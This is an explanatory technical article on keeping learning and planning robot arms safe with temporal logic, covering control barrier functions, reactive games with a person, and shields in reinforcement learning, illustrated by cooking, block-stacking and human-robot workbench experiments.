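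The optimisation is small because the correction has only four components, three for the hand's velocity and one for the gripper's. With flat boundaries it is a quadratic program, which existing solvers handle quickly. The forbidden zone around the grill is an ellipsoid, which makes the constraint quadratic too. The calculation needs nothing from the policy except its action, so engineers can also put a barrier layer on a large pretrained policy. Other systems replace an unsafe action with one from a set of safe actions computed in advance.

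To keep the number of constraints low, Li and colleagues enforce only the part of the trap guard that is closest to coming true. But if the hand is 10 cm from one forbidden zone and 11 cm from another, only the first has a barrier at that step, and no constraint would prevent a single 12 cm movement into the second. Short steps make this unlikely. The team notes that a designer can enforce all the parts at once, which prevents violations everywhere but may restrict the robot too much.

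### Training with and without the barrier

The team trained the robots entirely in simulation, for six hours on cooking and three on serving. The policy was a neural network with four hidden layers. Its inputs included the positions of the hand, the gripper, the plates, the ketchup and the grill, the angle of the grill switch, and the automaton's state. The team trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The plates and the ketchup started in random places. Each episode also began in a random automaton state, so the Jaco arm could practise applying ketchup before it had learned to turn on the grill.

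To test the barriers, Li and colleagues recorded the lowest value of h as training progressed. With the barriers active, it stayed above zero throughout for both robots. In a comparison run without enforcing the barriers, the episode ended whenever h fell below zero, and the robot received that negative value as a penalty. The lowest values rose gradually as the robots learned to avoid the forbidden zones, but only after they had entered them many times.

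The team then trained each robot in four setups, for the same time and with the same settings:

- the automaton's reward alone
- the reward and the barriers
- the reward and the knowledge base
- the reward, the barriers and the knowledge base

People gave 200 demonstrations per robot by remote control in the simulator, and two further policies were trained to imitate them. One used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the demonstrated action in each state. The other used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the robot practises until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations.

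Li and colleagues ran every final policy 30 times for up to 400 steps, with the plates and ketchup in new positions each time. A run counted as a success if its robustness was above zero. The barriers noticeably raised the success rate of both robots. The knowledge base also helped, mostly with serving. The serving automaton branches according to whether a customer and a hot dog are present, so removing impossible transitions simplifies its reward, whereas the cooking automaton barely branches. Both imitation policies failed at cooking. GAIL occasionally succeeded at serving, but behaviour cloning never did. GAIL's movements resembled the demonstrations but were not accurate enough to satisfy the formula.

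The paper presents the success rates only in charts, and 30 runs give a rough estimate. For a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, the estimated success rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The imitation methods also ran with default settings, so their failure may be partly due to a lack of tuning.

Li and colleagues give two reasons why restricting an arm's movements helps it learn. First, a policy with barriers doesn't have to learn where the forbidden zones are, so it only has to learn the task. Second, violations end the episode in the comparison setup, so an arm without barriers gets less practice at the later stages of the recipe.

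The second reason depends on how the team designed the comparison, because a designer could instead penalise a violation and let the episode continue. Li and Belta did this in the earlier work, where a simulated robot had to visit goals while staying inside a channel. Without the barrier, the robot could leave the channel, receive a penalty and continue. Training reached similar returns with and without the barrier. The researchers then ran 20 test trials of each policy with the barrier switched on, and the policies trained with it succeeded more often. Policies trained without it had sometimes relied on leaving the channel to get around moving obstacles or reach a goal, and were more likely to get stuck at the channel's edge when the barrier kept them inside. An engineer who plans to run a robot with a barrier should therefore train it with the same barrier.

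Correcting unsafe motions isn't always enough to get a robot around an obstacle. In one of Li and Belta's simulations, a hand-designed controller steered the robot towards the nearest goal, which lay outside the channel. The barrier stopped the robot at the edge, where it stayed. With a learned policy added, the robot turned towards a different, reachable goal. However, robots trained with the barrier passed closer to the moving obstacles because the channel left less room to avoid them. These obstacles had no barrier of their own because their dynamics were unknown.

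### What the guarantee covers

The barrier applies in training and deployment, but it protects the physical arm only if the model, the measurements and the barrier are correct.

The policy in the hot-dog experiment controls a path for the hand, and a separate controller moves the joints to follow it. The linear model describes that path and ignores the arm's mass, motors and joint limits. The simulation used the same model to compute each next point on the path, so the positive values of h show that the correction worked as designed, but not that the model fits a real arm. The team ran the learned policies on the physical robots without further training and acknowledges that performance there depends largely on how closely each robot tracks its path. If the planned path has 1.1 cm of clearance and the hand strays from it by 2 cm, the hand may enter the forbidden zone even though h was never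 negative. Enlarging the zone by the greatest expected tracking error would restore the margin.

The barriers also constrain only the hand's position. Li and colleagues assume that collisions don't depend on its orientation, and they leave the arm's configuration out of the path. The robot can therefore hit the grill with its elbow, or with a ketchup bottle that sticks out beyond its hand, without violating a constraint.

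Position measurement is another weak point. Motion-capture cameras tracked the plates, the grill and the ketchup, but not the sausage or the bun. The team inferred those positions from where each item had started and where the robot had put it. If the sausage rolled off its plate, the automaton could move on to the next stage of the recipe. A kitchen without motion capture would need another source of accurate positions for the barrier condition to be meaningful.

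The guarantee also requires h to be positive at the start, and every change of automaton state can introduce new barriers. For example, a rule might forbid the robot from returning to region A once it has visited. When the new barrier takes effect, the robot is still inside A, where h is negative. The condition then makes the robot leave gradually, but the safety proof doesn't apply until it has left.

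The automaton gets larger as the formula does. The cooking automaton has 22 states and 43 transitions, and the serving automaton has 8 states and 22 transitions. Li and colleagues consider these sizes manageable but warn that larger formulas or knowledge bases could make the reward complicated enough to harm learning. They propose keeping several small automata, perhaps one per template, and giving the policy the current state of each.

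The automaton makes failures easier to locate, because the team can start the robot in any automaton state and measure how often it reaches the next one. In these tests, reaching a position was the easiest stage. Turning the grill on and off took longer to learn because the arm earned a reward only when it flipped the switch. Applying ketchup took the most time and had a lower final success rate, since it involves many small steps and large changes in the hand's position and orientation.

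### Barriers for partly unknown dynamics

Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, relax the assumption of a known model. They write the robot's motion as

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s) · u + d(s)

where f and g are known and d, which covers effects such as friction or rough terrain, is not. As the robot moves, a *Gaussian process* estimates d from the recorded data. It gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every state, with a larger σ where the robot has little experience. The correction program then allows for values of d within a chosen number of standard deviations of μ.

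The guarantee becomes probabilistic. If the estimate of each of the n components of d stays within its band with probability 1 − δ, the robot stays in the safe set with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For an arm with seven joint angles and seven joint velocities, n is 14, so δ = 0.01 gives a lower bound of 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.87. A useful guarantee for a whole arm would need a much smaller δ, which would widen the bands and make the robot move more cautiously.

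Cai and Vasile use an *exponential* control barrier function, which limits h together with its rates of change, so it also suits robots whose actions are forces. A force changes the velocity first and the position only later, so an arm moving quickly towards the grill may be unable to stop in time even while it is still far away. When the motors are too weak to satisfy the condition, the optimisation can relax it for a large penalty, so that the robot always receives an action. The probability then applies only to a set somewhat larger than the safe one.

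They also found that a learner needs information about its corrections. If the program corrects every unsafe action without signalling this to the learner, nothing trains the policy to stop proposing such actions, and it may stay near the edge of the safe set. Their method replaces the reward at a corrected step with a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, and records the policy's proposed action rather than the corrected one. The corrections then shrank towards zero during training.

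The tests used a simulated cart-pole, a pendulum, a car and a Mars rover, but no arm. The barriers improved safety in training, and penalising the corrections improved it further. The extra computation was sometimes considerable, raising training time on the rover's repeating task from 22.7 to 40.4 hours. The pendulum's assumed physical parameters, including its mass and length, were wrong by 40%. Mass and length also determine how strongly a torque acts on the pendulum, so the model's error depended on the action as well as the state. The theorem covers only errors that depend on the state alone. It also assumes that d varies smoothly, which would be hard to defend when a gripper strikes a jar.

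### Barriers for rules with deadlines

The hot-dog recipe expresses its five-minute wait with a predicate for elapsed time. Barriers can also enforce the deadlines in signal temporal logic rules if h changes with time. *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2020) used such barriers to control groups of simulated robots.

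Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, apply them throughout reinforcement learning. The reward concerns only the robot's main job, and the barrier makes the robot meet its deadlines. For a single target, the barrier value is the time that the robot can spare:

b = time left − (distance + target's top speed × time left) / (robot's top speed − largest disturbance)

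For example, a robot must reach a charger 6 m away within 10 seconds. It can move at 1 m/s, but disturbances can slow it by up to 0.2 m/s. If the charger is stationary, the robot's spare time in the worst case, b, is 10 − 6/0.8 = 2.5 seconds. If the charger can move at 0.1 m/s, it could get 1 m farther away in 10 seconds, so b = 10 − 7/0.8 = 1.25 seconds. The robot may explore while b is positive, and as b approaches zero, the corrections steer it to the charger. When there are several targets, the program chooses an order, adds up the worst-case travel times and enforces the tightest deadline.

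This goes further than the hot-dog system, where the barrier prevents violations but the robot relies on learning alone to complete the recipe. It is possible because a requirement to "eventually" do something becomes a safety rule once it has a deadline. The method assumes that the robot can move in any direction at a known top speed, and Yüksel and colleagues tested it only in simulation. For an arm, the worst-case travel time between two poses would also have to account for joint limits and obstacles.

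Time-varying barriers depend on a correct clock. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (Malik, 2026) simulated two robots on crossing paths that had to stay at least 1 m apart over the next 0.35 seconds. The time-varying barrier required a wide gap at first and a narrower one later. When Malik set the clock back by 0.9 seconds mid-manoeuvre, the required gap widened, the correction program had no solution, and the robots collided. Malik's alternative removes time from the barrier by using the most distance the robots could close in 0.35 seconds. At 1 m/s each, they could close 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 m, so the barrier always keeps them at least 1.7 m apart. The robots therefore need more space, and the method handles only "always" rules, so it can't ensure that a robot reaches its charger on time.

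## An arm that plans while a person moves its objects

The hot-dog robots chose one movement at a time, and a program corrected unsafe movements just before they happened. Before the arm moves, a planner instead searches for a complete sequence of actions that satisfies the formula. If a person then moves the objects, that sequence may no longer work. *Reactive Task and Motion Planning under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Shen Li, Park and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner for this situation. (Shen Li is not the Li of the toaster and hot-dog experiments.) In the paper, a UR5 arm carries blocks across a table while a person moves, adds or removes blocks, or provides a tray.

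Such a planner has to choose both the order of the actions and the path of the joints during each one, which roboticists call *task and motion planning*. *Towards Manipulation Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (He, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2015) had already described a way to do this for formulas about objects and locations, without a person in the scene.

### From a table of objects to a graph

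In a test by He and colleagues, a simulated PR2 robot serves drinks and snacks at a counter. The robot and the objects together have a 34-dimensional configuration space. The team's first experiments suggested that searching this space directly, with an automaton checking each candidate path, would take too much computation.

The planner therefore starts from a *symbolic abstraction*, a finite graph that leaves out exact positions. Each node records where every object is, where the hand is, what it holds and which of four actions the robot is performing: moving with an empty hand, grasping, carrying or placing. Every location holds at most one object. With L locations and n objects, the graph has

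2(L + 1) · (L + 1)! / (L + 1 − n)!

valid nodes. Seven locations and four objects give 2 × 8 × 1,680 = 26,880.

The planner then pairs each node with a state of the formula's automaton to form the product states described earlier. A path from the initial product state to one where the automaton accepts is a plan that satisfies the formula. The pairing is needed because the automaton alone allows physically impossible steps. For "offer snacks to all three customers", the automaton's shortest accepting path is a single step in which the snack box stands in front of all three customers at once. The pairing removes this path because no node of the abstraction puts the box in three places.

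The formulas are in *co-safe* LTL, a fragment in which a finite prefix of a run is enough to show that the run satisfies the formula. This fragment includes strong until, so it can express `¬lifted U lid_on`, but it has no "always".

Next, the robot needs a path for its joints. The program calculates grasps and placements in advance and passes each remaining movement to a sampling-based motion planner, which tries random configurations and connects those it can join without a collision. If this planner runs out of time, the program increases the weight of that movement's edge in the graph and searches again for the plan with the lowest total weight. A movement that keeps failing becomes less likely to appear in a plan, but the program never rules it out, which is sensible because a random search can miss a feasible path through a narrow gap.

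He and colleagues ran the planner 50 times on each of three tasks. It always found a plan within 100 seconds.

| Task | Automaton states | Product states | Choosing actions | Finding motions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve customer 1 a drink | 2 | 44,100 | 2.8 s | 12.3 s |
| Offer snacks to all three customers | 8 | 75,511 | 4.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Replace a drink, then offer snacks and show the tip jar to everyone | 27 | 498,000 | 33.1 s | 31.2 s |

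In the first task, other objects occupied both places in front of customer 1, so the arm had to move one of them first.

The method is *probabilistically complete*, meaning that if a satisfying path exists, the chance of missing it approaches zero as planning time increases. This holds only if the grasps and placements calculated in advance cover every way of handling the objects that the task might need.

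### Replanning after an interruption

Li and colleagues tested their planner on the formula

`F G all_objects_in_r2`

which requires all objects to end up in region r2 and stay there. Their abstraction records only the region of each object, so R regions and n objects give Rⁿ states. Five regions and six objects give 5⁶ = 15,625 states, and the formula's two automaton states double this to 31,250.

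The graph changes when a person adds an object, and rebuilding all of it would be slow, so the program builds only the part its search reaches. It searches with A*, an algorithm that explores the most promising paths first, and measures each path by how far the robot's hand travels. It stores the distance for each movement so that later searches can reuse it.

The arm can handle many interruptions without a new plan because a *behaviour tree*, a structure that repeatedly checks which action to run, sits between the planner and the motors. For the action "carry block 1 from r1 to r2", the tree checks whether block 1 is in r1 and ignores unrelated blocks. The arm can therefore keep carrying block 1 if the person moves block 2, and can repeat the action if the person puts block 1 back in r1. The program calls the planner only when no stored action fits the new situation.

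The main simulated test used three blocks and a tray. The lowest-cost plan was to load the blocks onto the tray, move the tray and unload it. In each run, a simulated person moved, removed or added one block at a random moment. The team compared A* using stored costs with plain A* and with Dijkstra's algorithm, which searches without an estimate of the remaining cost. The table gives the average total replanning time, with the average time for the whole task in brackets.

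| Change | A* with stored costs | A* | Dijkstra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block moved | 0.7 s (467 s) | 33.5 s (530 s) | 30.4 s (562 s) |
| Block removed | 0.1 s (394 s) | 52.6 s (536 s) | 60.5 s (478 s) |
| Block added | 20.6 s (647 s) | 89.6 s (735 s) | 116.2 s (721 s) |

Each combination had 30 runs, and the arm completed the task in all 270. The first plan took about 68 seconds with every method because there were no stored costs to reuse. The team also demonstrated the system on a physical UR5 with a camera on its wrist, once with a tray and once without. The arm completed both demonstrations, but the paper gives no success rate for repeated physical trials.

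Li and colleagues attribute the perfect score in simulation to their system's guarantee of completion. However, in *Efficient Symbolic Reactive Synthesis for Finite-Horizon Tasks*, He, Wells and colleagues (2019) argue that replanning cannot guarantee completion, because the robot may reach a situation from which the task is impossible. Much of the difference comes from the formula, which contains no safety rule that the arm could permanently violate, and an arm can usually correct a misplaced block by moving it again. The simulated person also interfered only once per run.

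The published algorithm would need a change to handle rules that depend on the past, because it starts every new search from the automaton's initial state. This is harmless for `F G all_objects_in_r2`, where only the end of the run matters. With the raw-chicken rule, however, a restart would erase the record that the gripper was contaminated.

### A game with two blocks

*Reactive synthesis* accounts for the person's possible moves before the arm starts. It produces a strategy that assigns an action to every situation the person could bring about, rather than a single sequence of actions. A program computes this strategy by treating the task as a game between the arm and the person.

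Suppose a table has a near area, which the arm and the person can both reach, and a far area, which only the arm can reach. There is a heavy block and a fragile block. The arm has to build a tower in the near area with the fragile block on top, and the heavy block must never rest on the fragile one:

`F (fragile_on_heavy ∧ heavy_near) ∧ G ¬heavy_on_fragile`

The person may make one move, which is to pick up a block in the near area and put it down anywhere in that area, including on the other block. If the person and the arm both try to act, the person goes first. The game ends when the tower is complete.

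At the start, the heavy block is far and the fragile one is near. The shortest plan takes two moves, bringing the heavy block near and then putting the fragile block on it. After the first move, both blocks are within the person's reach, and the person can put the heavy block on the fragile one. That breaks the rule permanently, so replanning can't help.

A safe strategy takes three moves. The arm carries the fragile block to the far area, brings the heavy block near and then places the fragile block on top. The person cannot reach both blocks until the tower is complete. The table shows the four arrangements in which the blocks are apart and the person still has a move.

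| Heavy block | Fragile block | Arm's next move | Arm moves to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | far | put fragile on heavy | 1 |
| far | far | bring heavy near | 2 |
| far | near | take fragile to the far area | 3 |
| near | near | none can guarantee the rule | – |

A program finds these answers by working backwards. He and colleagues define a *winning set*, which at first contains only the states where the task is complete. In each round, the program adds every state from which all the person's permitted moves and at least one of the arm's moves lead into the set. In the example, the state with the heavy block near and the fragile block far soon enters the set, because the person can only shift the heavy block around the near area, after which the arm can still finish. The state with both blocks near never enters the set while the person has a move left, because one of the person's moves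 breaks the rule.

The calculation stops when the starting state enters the winning set or when a round adds nothing. In the second case, no strategy can guarantee the task in this model. An engineer can then change the model or the rule, or look for a plan that violates the rule as little as possible. The winning set has other uses, such as filtering the actions of an arm that is still learning.

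He and colleagues limit the person's moves because otherwise the person could keep shifting the heavy block forever and the arm would never get a turn. Each game state includes the number of moves the person has left, because the two-move plan becomes safe once the person has used their single move.

### The cost of solving a game

The strategy can also respect a limit on time or energy. He, Lahijanian and colleagues (2017), in *Reactive Synthesis For Finite Tasks Under Resource Constraints*, describe an arm that stacks cups in a pyramid with 3,000 units of energy while a person may move cups up to five times. The arm must not place a cup unless both cups that support it are there. For each game state, the program calculates the energy needed in the worst case:

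cost = max(worst cost after a person's move, cheapest arm action plus the cost after it)

The first implementation listed every game state separately and in practice could handle only three objects in pick-and-place tasks. The 2019 version uses *binary decision diagrams*, which store a set of states as a compressed yes-or-no function, so it can process many similar states at once. He and colleagues report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude and used the resulting strategy to build an arch with a UR5.

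The formula also adds to the computation required. According to Tumova and colleagues, translating an LTL formula for endless runs can produce an automaton exponentially larger than the formula, although in practice it is usually much smaller. The automaton may also be *nondeterministic*, meaning that it has several possible next states and accepts a run if any sequence of choices works. For `F G all_objects_in_r2`, one such choice is the moment after which the objects will stay in r2. This works when the planner controls everything that happens next, but in a game the person may later move an object out of r2. Games therefore generally need a deterministic automaton, whose size can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. Restricting the logic, for example to co-safe formulas, reduces the computation.

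### Leaving room for the person to help

A robot that plans for the worst case can end up avoiding people who would have helped it. In *Let's Collaborate*, Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian (2022) consider an arm that can build an arch either near a person or out of the person's reach. Building out of reach uses 5 units of energy. Building near the person uses 1 unit if the person doesn't interfere and 7 if they do. An arm that minimises its worst-case energy use therefore builds out of reach.

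The researchers minimise *regret* instead, which is the energy spent minus the least that would have been enough given what the person did.

| | Build near | Build out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Person interferes | 7 − 5 = 2 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Person doesn't interfere | 1 − 1 = 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

Building near the person has a maximum regret of 2, and building out of reach has a maximum regret of 4, so the arm starts near the person. The program considers only strategies that complete the task within a fixed energy budget, whatever the person does.

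Muvvala and colleagues tried this on a Franka Panda arm. The rule for the arch was that the green block may be on top only while both supports are in place. The arm had a budget of 10 units and could have used the cautious strategy, building the arch out of the person's reach, for 4. Instead it started near the person, who took a support away, and then finished out of reach. This used 6 units in total, 2 more than the cautious strategy. Seeking help is worthwhile only if the person is often willing to give it, and the paper shows individual runs but doesn't measure how often people would cooperate.

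Minimizing regret also takes more computation because the arm's planner has to keep track of how the person has behaved. The arch game had 48,843 product states. Raising the budget from 10 to 18 increased the final graph from 2.2 million to 10.5 million states, the computation time from 405 to 898 seconds, and the memory used from 6.1 to 21.9 GB. *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks* (2023) applies compressed representations to both the worst-case and the regret problem.

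Another approach models the person's behaviour with probabilities, which can be hard to obtain. Such models also ignore the person's own aims. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024) addresses the second problem with a model in which outcomes are uncertain and the person chooses moves strategically.

### Planning a continuous path

A symbolic plan sets the order of events but not their exact timing or the clearance around obstacles. To plan these as well, an engineer can write the rule in STL and treat the robot's position at each time step as an unknown. An optimiser then searches for positions that satisfy both the robot's dynamics and the formula.

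"Always" is the easy case. If the hand must always be at least 10 cm above the table, the program adds one inequality for each step:

height(t) − 10 ≥ r

The variable r can't exceed the smallest margin, so setting r to zero enforces the rule. If the program maximises r instead, it finds the most robust path.

"Or" requires a choice. Suppose a jar occupies the space from 40 to 60 cm along the table and is 30 cm tall. At every step, the hand must be to its left, above it or to its right. The program represents the options with three *binary variables*, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each of which is 0 or 1:

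- x ≤ 40 + M(1 − z₁)
- y ≥ 30 − M(1 − z₂)
- x ≥ 60 − M(1 − z₃)
- z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≥ 1

Here x is the hand's position along the table, y is the hand's height and M is a large number such as 1,000. If z₂ is 1, the second line requires a height of at least 30 cm. If z₁ is 0, the first line allows any position up to 1,040 cm, so it has no effect. The last line ensures that at least one of the three conditions applies.

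"Eventually" means that a condition holds at one or more time steps, and Tumova and colleagues encode it with one binary variable per step to select when the condition holds. When "eventually" appears inside "always", a direct encoding needs a separate set of these variables for each starting step.

A ten-second path with ten steps per second needs 300 binary variables for the jar alone. Doubling the duration, halving the time step or adding a second jar doubles this number. The solver may have to consider combinations of these variables, and with every known method the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with their number. Longer time steps require fewer variables, but the hand could pass through the jar between two steps.

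Solvers can often find the best path in reasonable time if the dynamics and predicates are linear or convex. Arms are harder to plan for because the hand's position depends on sines and cosines of the joint angles. *Task and Motion Planning for Manipulator Arms With Metric Temporal Logic Specifications* (Saha and Julius, 2018) splits the problem in two, using integer optimisation to plan where the hand should be and then gradient descent to find motions for the arm.

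Smooth approximations avoid binary variables altogether. One of them replaces the maximum of several margins μ with a weighted average:

Σ μ·exp(ημ) / Σ exp(ημ)

For margins of 1 and −2 with η = 1, this gives 0.86, slightly below the true maximum of 1. A weighted average never exceeds the maximum, and the logarithmic formula given earlier underestimates the minimum. If a program uses both approximations and applies "not" only to individual predicates, a positive score proves that the path satisfies the temporal-logic formula at the measured moments. The optimisation can still get stuck on a poor path, so it needs a good initial guess.

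These methods plan a single path and don't account for a person's choices. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines STL optimisation with a search for opposing behaviour. The program makes a plan, then looks for the behaviour that most lowers the plan's robustness. If that behaviour breaks the rule, the program adds it to a list and makes a new plan that satisfies the rule against every behaviour on the list. This continues until the search finds no violation or no plan is possible. The paper's examples concern robots that hide or reveal their destinations, not arms. The plan is also fixed, so the robot can't respond to what the other agent actually does.

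### What can break the guarantee

A winning strategy guarantees that the symbolic run satisfies the formula, but whether the physical run does too depends partly on the abstraction. If the abstraction records only each object's region, a plan can satisfy its formula while the arm tips over a jar on the way. Li and colleagues also assume that the robot always observes the objects correctly, and their physical system identifies each object by its colour. In the two-block game, an arm that confused the blocks could build the forbidden tower itself.

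The person may also do something that the model leaves out. The formula that He and colleagues give their solver requires the robot to complete the task only if the person follows the modelled rules and stays within the move limit. After an unexpected move, the strategy guarantees nothing. Modelling more human behaviour broadens the guarantee but makes it harder to obtain. If the person in the two-block game could also reach the far area, the arm couldn't guarantee the rule from any of the four arrangements until the person had used the move. The game also ignores the person's body, so a separate program, such as one that uses a control barrier function, has to keep the arm from hitting a hand on its way to a block.

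An infeasible grasp can turn a winning state into a losing one. In the two-block game, the safe strategy starts by carrying the fragile block to the far area. If the gripper can't pick up that block from where it stands, the arm can make progress only by bringing the heavy block near, which gives the person a chance to break the rule. The 2015 planner would discover a failed movement during planning and try another route, but a strategy computed only on the symbolic graph may depend on a movement that the arm can't make. Even a feasible grasp can slip. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that a valid plan can still end in a contact error from which the robot can't recover, and they find little formal support for long tasks with a lot of contact.

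## An arm kept from unsafe actions while it learns beside a person

The planners in the previous section decide everything the arm does. A *shield* leaves the decisions to a learned policy and blocks or replaces an action only if no later actions could guarantee that the arm keeps the safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning, where a robot's first movements are close to random. A program builds the shield from two automata before training starts. One tracks the safety rule, like the automaton for the jar, and the other describes every way the surroundings could respond to an action.

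### Finding the safe states

Suppose an arm works next to a person and must be at rest whenever the person touches it:

`G (contact → stopped)`

The arm has speeds from 0 to 3 and can change its speed by one level per step. The person is far away, near or in contact, and can come one stage closer per step. A stopped arm can stay stopped, so it is safe wherever the person is. That leaves six states in which the arm is moving and the person isn't touching it.

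At the start of the calculation, all six states are marked safe. Each round removes every state in which no action is certain to keep the arm within the remaining safe states, whatever the person does.

- Round 1 removes "near" at speeds 2 and 3. Even if the arm brakes, it will still be moving one step later, when the person may be touching it.
- Round 2 removes "far" at speed 3. Braking brings the arm to speed 2, but by then the person may be near, and round 1 has already removed that state.
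- Round 3 removes nothing, so the calculation ends.

The shield then allows these actions:

| Person | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | hold speed or brake | brake | unsafe |
| near | brake | unsafe | unsafe |

When the arm is at speed 1 and the person is far away, the arm may not accelerate, because the person could be near one step later. The arm can therefore be at speed 2 only if it begins at that speed. A stopped arm may start moving only while the person is far away.

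In the two-block game, the winning set grew from the states where the task was complete. Here the set shrinks, because a rule that must hold forever has no final state to work back from. If the rule depends on the past, the same calculation runs on product states.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre water tank that must never run dry or overflow to show why a shield must look ahead. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. While it is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second and the outflow may be zero, so opening it can add 6 litres before it can close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The full game has 602 states.

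The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, learning algorithms that converge on ordinary problems still converge if the learner observes the shield's state and the rule for choosing substitutes stays fixed. A policy trained with a shield may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on in deployment.

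Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and an Atari game. The shielded learners never broke their rules, and most of them learned faster than unshielded ones. In the Atari game, the shield did not change the learner's performance.

### A stop kept in reserve

An arm has too many states for this method. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports that it suits only small, discrete state spaces, and that an established method for computing safe sets in continuous systems becomes infeasible beyond four dimensions. The joint angles and velocities of a six-joint arm already make twelve dimensions, not counting the person.

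Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, therefore don't compute the whole safe set. They rely on the fact that an arm at rest counts as safe, and let the arm move only while it has a verified way to stop in time. Their requirement comes from an industrial standard for robot safety: the arm must come to a complete stop before any collision with a person could happen. They state it in words. An LTL version is

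`G (contact_possible → stopped)`

where `contact_possible` means that, judging from the latest measurements, the person could have reached the arm by that moment.

The policy chooses a target position for the joints five times a second, and the shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds. Each check compares two *reachable sets*, which contain every position a body could occupy during a given period. The program builds these sets from *capsules*, which are cylinders with rounded ends.

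- For the person, a system such as motion capture measures the positions of the joints to within a known error. The program assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s, a value from another standard. It makes each capsule large enough to contain the body part wherever it could go before the arm has stopped.
- For the arm, each link gets a capsule that encloses its planned movement up to the moment when it comes to rest.

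The movement is safe if no arm capsule touches a person capsule. This is quick to test because two capsules overlap only if the distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii. A full check took 0.5 milliseconds on average.

The space the person needs depends on how fast the arm can brake. The joints accelerate gently in normal motion, but for emergency stops the program uses their physical limits of 10 rad/s² for acceleration and 400 rad/s³ for its rate of change. A joint turning at its top speed of 2 rad/s then needs about 2/10 + 10/400 = 0.225 seconds to stop, and in that time a hand moving at 2 m/s can travel 0.45 m. With the gentle limits of 2 rad/s² and 15 rad/s³, stopping would take about 1.13 seconds, and the capsules would have to allow for 2.3 m of movement.

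The shield repeats these steps:

1. While the arm performs one short piece of motion, the program plans the next piece and a braking manoeuvre that would follow it.
2. It checks both against the person's reachable set.
3. If both are safe, the arm performs the next piece and keeps the new braking manoeuvre in reserve.
4. Otherwise, the arm begins the braking manoeuvre that the program verified one step earlier.

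The arm starts at rest, and every piece of motion it performs has a verified stop after it, so by induction the arm always has a safe stop available. If the path clears while the arm is braking, it can speed up again.

The arm brakes by slowing down along its planned path, so the program never checks whether the arm could swerve out of the way instead. The program can therefore block movements that the full calculation of safe states would allow.

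### Training next to a simulated person

Thumm and Althoff trained a simulated six-joint arm mounted on a workbench. A simulated person walked up to the bench and used a wrench, following a recording of a real person's movements. The recording's position and start time varied between episodes.

In one experiment, the arm had to reach random joint positions. In the other, the person blocked the shortest path to the goal, so the arm had to go around or wait. The baseline used the same learning algorithm without the shield. Each policy trained for 6,000 episodes of up to 100 decisions.

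| Experiment | Measure | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals | Episodes with a dangerous collision | about 20% | none |
| Random goals | Success rate after training | about 65% | about 65% |
| Person in the way | Episodes with a dangerous collision | almost all at first, later about 25% | none |
| Person in the way | Result of training | did not learn to reach the goal | learned to go around the person |

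A rate of 20% would mean about 1,200 dangerous collisions during training. With the shield and random goals, about 10% of episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which the rule permits. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the goal.

In the experiment with random goals, the arm learned slightly faster without the shield. When a person was in the way, the arm learned the task only with the shield, because without it collisions ended most early episodes before the arm could find a way around.

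The baseline's reward may also have hurt its performance. The arm received −1 for every decision until it reached the goal, so an episode that ended in a collision at the tenth decision scored −10, which was better than the −19 for a detour that reached the goal at the twentieth. Thumm and Althoff also tried penalizing collisions heavily and having the arm make decisions more often, but neither change helped the baseline.

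Both experiments used a single recording of human motion, and neither involved a physical robot. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) later built *Human-Robot Gym*, a simulated benchmark that includes a shield, and tested learning algorithms on six collaborative tasks. When the reward also encouraged imitating an expert's actions, the learned policy could outperform the expert.

### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

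Krasowski and colleagues compare the ways a shield can change an action. Suppose the policy proposes turning a joint at 0.6 rad/s. The joint can turn at −1 to 1 rad/s, but only speeds from −0.2 to 0.2 rad/s are safe.

| Method | Speed of the joint |
|---|---|
| Replacement with a failsafe action | 0, if the failsafe is to stop |
| Replacement with a random safe action | anything from −0.2 to 0.2 |
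| Projection to the nearest safe action | 0.2 |
| Masking, by rescaling the policy's range to the safe range | (0.6 + 1) × 0.4/2 − 0.2 = 0.12 |

Thumm and Althoff's shield replaces unsafe motions with a stop, while the barriers in the hot-dog experiment project them onto the safe set. Masking removes the unsafe actions from a finite list. When actions are continuous, it rescales proposals, including safe ones, so a safe speed of 0.1 in the example becomes 0.02. The rescaling also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range.

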